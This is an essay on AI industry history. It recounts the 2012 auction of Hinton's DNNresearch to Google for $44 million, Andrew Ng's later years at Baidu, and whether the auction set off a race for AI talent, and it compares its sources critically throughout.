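AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn. Krizhevsky had trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, an unsigned summary of the NeurIPS talk. Kai Yu, who had met Hinton at a conference and had recently joined Baidu, noticed how accurate it was. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article about the rivalries behind modern AI, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write that Baidu offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join the company in Beijing. Their sources were three people familiar with the offer.

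Hinton turned Baidu down, but the size of the offer surprised him. "We did not know how much we were worth," he told the Times. After consulting lawyers and experts on acquisitions, he decided to auction DNNresearch, a company that consisted of himself and his two students and had no products.

They needed a company because they wanted acquisition money instead of salary money. As Hinton explained at NeurIPS, "one's 10 times bigger than the other" (quoted by TeamDay). Employers have to keep a salary roughly in line with what colleagues earn, but a buyer can pay whatever it thinks a company is worth, even if all it gets is the staff. Hackford blurs this distinction when she cites the $44 million that Google eventually paid as an example of the "astronomical salaries" that technology companies offered researchers.

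In the extract from his prologue, Metz writes that Hinton ran the auction from his hotel room at a Lake Tahoe casino during the annual conference now known as NeurIPS, and that the companies bid by email. After each bid, they had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. If nobody did, the last bidder won. In 2025, Hinton also recalled the million-dollar minimum and the slot machines ringing downstairs.

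The four bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind was then about two years old, and its first major investment had been £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel and his firm. It couldn't match the others in cash, so it bid with its own shares and soon dropped out.

Metz has published two conflicting accounts of what happened next. In the extract, Microsoft left, came back, and then left for good when the price was about $22 million. In the 2023 article, Microsoft first quit after the price had passed $30 million, rejoined at $37 million and then quit again. The later account is more likely to be right, because it draws on documents from the auction, and people seldom remember a series of numbers accurately years afterwards. The difference matters a little for Microsoft's reputation, since it gave up at about half the final price in the first account but stayed in until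 near the end in the second.

The article also contains mistakes, such as the claim that AI identified cats on YouTube "with 16% accuracy", which confuses the cat unit's score with the network's 15.8% accuracy on ImageNet's 22,000 categories. But the reporters mention the scientific paper behind these scores in passing, and their error gives little reason to doubt the figures they took from the auction's records.

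Baidu and Google raised the price to $42 million, then $43 million, then $44 million. By then it was nearly midnight, according to the extract, and Hinton suspended the bidding until the next day. In the morning he told the bidders the auction was over and he had chosen a buyer. People at Google thought he was joking when he said he would stop at $44 million, because the bids were still going up.

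The three didn't split that price equally. Coinlive gives Hinton's share as 40%, which would be $17.6 million, compared with about $14.7 million for an equal third. Hinton told his Edinburgh interviewers that he worked at Google only half time, from 2013 to 2023.

### The winner Hinton wanted

Hinton said at NeurIPS in 2025 that he had meant Google to win. Metz had already written in the extract that Hinton later admitted wanting this all along. Hinton is the source of both accounts, so their agreement adds little evidence.

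Hinton's actions are better evidence of his motives than his memories are. He stopped the auction while two companies were still bidding, even though each further bid would have added at least a million dollars, so he must have wanted something besides money. But the auction would have ended the same way whether he chose Google during his internship, halfway through the auction or at midnight with the price at $44 million, so its ending doesn't show when he made up his mind.

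Hinton also had a practical reason not to choose Baidu. Its original offer was for a job in Beijing, and his back was so bad that, as Hackford puts it, he literally could not sit down. In the extract, Metz writes that Kai Yu had guessed Hinton would join an American company for this reason.

If Hinton had settled on Google before the first bid, Microsoft and Baidu would have helped set the price of a company they had little chance of buying. Google would have paid tens of millions of dollars more than Baidu's first offer for people who wanted to join it anyway. It is hard to know how fixed Hinton's preference was, because Google never stopped bidding and he never had to choose between it and a much better offer.

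Hinton had signed agreements not to name the bidders. Metz names all four, so he probably learned about the losing companies from other people, and his description of Yu's thoughts suggests that Yu was one of his sources. The bids and the price are fairly secure because they don't depend on Hinton's word, but the account relies on him for his reasons for stopping the auction and for most of what he and his students said to one another in the hotel room.

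### Ng goes to Baidu

Baidu hired Ng as its chief scientist in May 2014, seventeen months after losing Hinton to Google. He took charge of its research labs in Beijing and Silicon Valley.

Baidu had reason to hire Ng beyond its failure to get Hinton. In January 2013, soon after the auction at Lake Tahoe, it set up its own Institute of Deep Learning under Kai Yu, and the institute had been running for more than a year when Ng arrived. A company with a growing research group had good reason to want a famous scientist to lead it, whatever the outcome of the auction. Baidu had asked Hinton to move to Beijing, but Ng could do much of the job from California, where he lived.

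Yu may also have helped Baidu recruit Ng. Coinlive says that he did, and that he later left to found a company called Horizon. Coinlive is too careless a source to settle the matter, but his involvement is plausible because he had approached Hinton and was running the group that Ng would oversee.

Two changes had made the offer easier for Ng to accept. Coursera had just appointed Richard Levin, a former president of Yale, as its chief executive, so Ng no longer had to help run the company from day to day. He had needed Google's data centres in 2011, but other companies could now give him enough computing power. In 2013 his Stanford group, including Adam Coates, trained a network with a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with graphics chips. Google had used a thousand machines to train the network in the cat paper, which had as many weights.

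Coates also went to Baidu and led its artificial intelligence laboratory in Silicon Valley. His team built Deep Speech, a speech recognition system that used one large neural network in place of several stages that engineers had previously designed by hand. The team followed the same reasoning as Coates's old chart of accuracy against size, so it wanted more recordings and computing power and relied less on specialist knowledge of speech.

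Ng announced in March 2017 that he was leaving Baidu. In a public letter, he wrote that its artificial intelligence group had grown to about 1,300 people, including 300 in its research division. He wanted to spread AI more widely and saw opportunities both for new companies and within large ones. Within a year, in keeping with that aim, he had started DeepLearning.AI, which sells online courses, and Landing AI, which helps manufacturers use AI.

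Ng may also have had reasons for resigning that he didn't make public. Two months before the letter, Baidu had made Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive, its chief operating officer, with broad authority over its technology. Having a new superior may have led Ng to reconsider his plans, but that is only a guess from the timing, and his own account is reasonable without it.

### Did the auction start a race?

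Metz compares the auction to a starting gun, and the title of the Wired extract says it set off a race. Finkle's *In 'Genius Makers' Cade Metz Tells Tale*, an introduction to an Nvidia podcast, calls the story Metz's favourite anecdote. A heading in a report on a conversation with Metz by Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, says the auction "changed everything".

There was certainly a race after the auction. In December 2016, Lewis-Kraus described an "arms race for A.I. talent" over the previous four years among Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu, which puts its start in the month of the auction. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reports that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. They were therefore already spending about $2 billion a year before AlexNet. Since the article compares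 only those two years, the rise could have begun at any point between them.

Companies were recruiting before the bidding opened. *machine learning futures 2* (2016), a blog post about the field's relations with industry, describes Google as the leader and the others as followers. Yahoo had also been early, but it announced large layoffs in 2012, and Microsoft took on much of its New York laboratory. Amazon, which did not bid for Hinton, held a reception at the same Lake Tahoe conference and announced that it, too, would recruit machine learning researchers. It would have planned the reception before it could know how the auction ended.

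Some companies were already using Hinton's methods. In a 2023 conversation transcribed in Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*, Hinton describes a speech recognition model that two of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, built in 2009. It did slightly better than methods that large teams had spent thirty years improving. Dahl took it to Microsoft and Mohamed took it to IBM. Another student, Navdeep Jaitly, wanted to stay in Canada and offered to spend a summer showing BlackBerry how to use it. BlackBerry wasn't interested, so he took it to Google, which had a version working on Android phones by 2012. Hinton thinks this product and AlexNet together convinced senior executives by showing that neural networks worked for both speech and images.

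The four bidders' interest seems to have begun before the auction. Google had been paying for Google Brain since early 2011, Baidu had hired Yu before he made his offer, and DeepMind had been in business since 2010.

In 2009, Microsoft, IBM and Google could get Hinton's speech research by taking on one of his students, and BlackBerry could have had it by hosting one for a summer. Three years later, Google paid $44 million for Hinton and two students. Because the sale was an auction, the losing bidders learned how much their rivals would pay.

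Even so, few people knew the price. Google's purchase of DNNresearch became public in March 2013, but even Metz found it hard to establish what Google had paid. Facebook, Apple and Amazon had not taken part in the auction, and a price they didn't know could hardly have drawn them into a race. The news that Google had hired Hinton could have drawn them in, and so could AlexNet itself, which any researcher could read about. The auction came only two months after the AlexNet paper, so their effects are difficult to separate, but the paper reached far more people.

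DeepMind is a better case for Metz, because it had been one of the bidders. Demis Hassabis had always told his employees that the company would stay independent. Metz and colleagues write that as large companies began competing for researchers, he decided he had to sell. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, nearly fifteen times what it had paid for DNNresearch. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept their demands for a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any human-level AI.

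The dates weaken this example somewhat. Metz and colleagues write that Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of 2012, at most a few weeks after the auction. If that is right, the two companies were probably already interested in DeepMind before the auction, which did more to change Hassabis's mind about selling than to make them want to buy. The sale did not happen until 2014.

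Buying a company also did not guarantee that its researchers would stay. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI in late 2015, less than three years after Google announced that it had bought his company. Rivals could make new offers and researchers could start their own companies, so the competition would probably have continued whatever price Hinton had accepted.

The auction may have had its clearest effect on Baidu. In the extract, Metz writes that Yu was happy despite losing, because bidding against Google had shown Baidu's leaders how important deep learning would become. Yu had a reason to tell it that way, since it turns his defeat into a success. But Baidu opened the Institute of Deep Learning the following month with him in charge, and hired Ng sixteen months after that.
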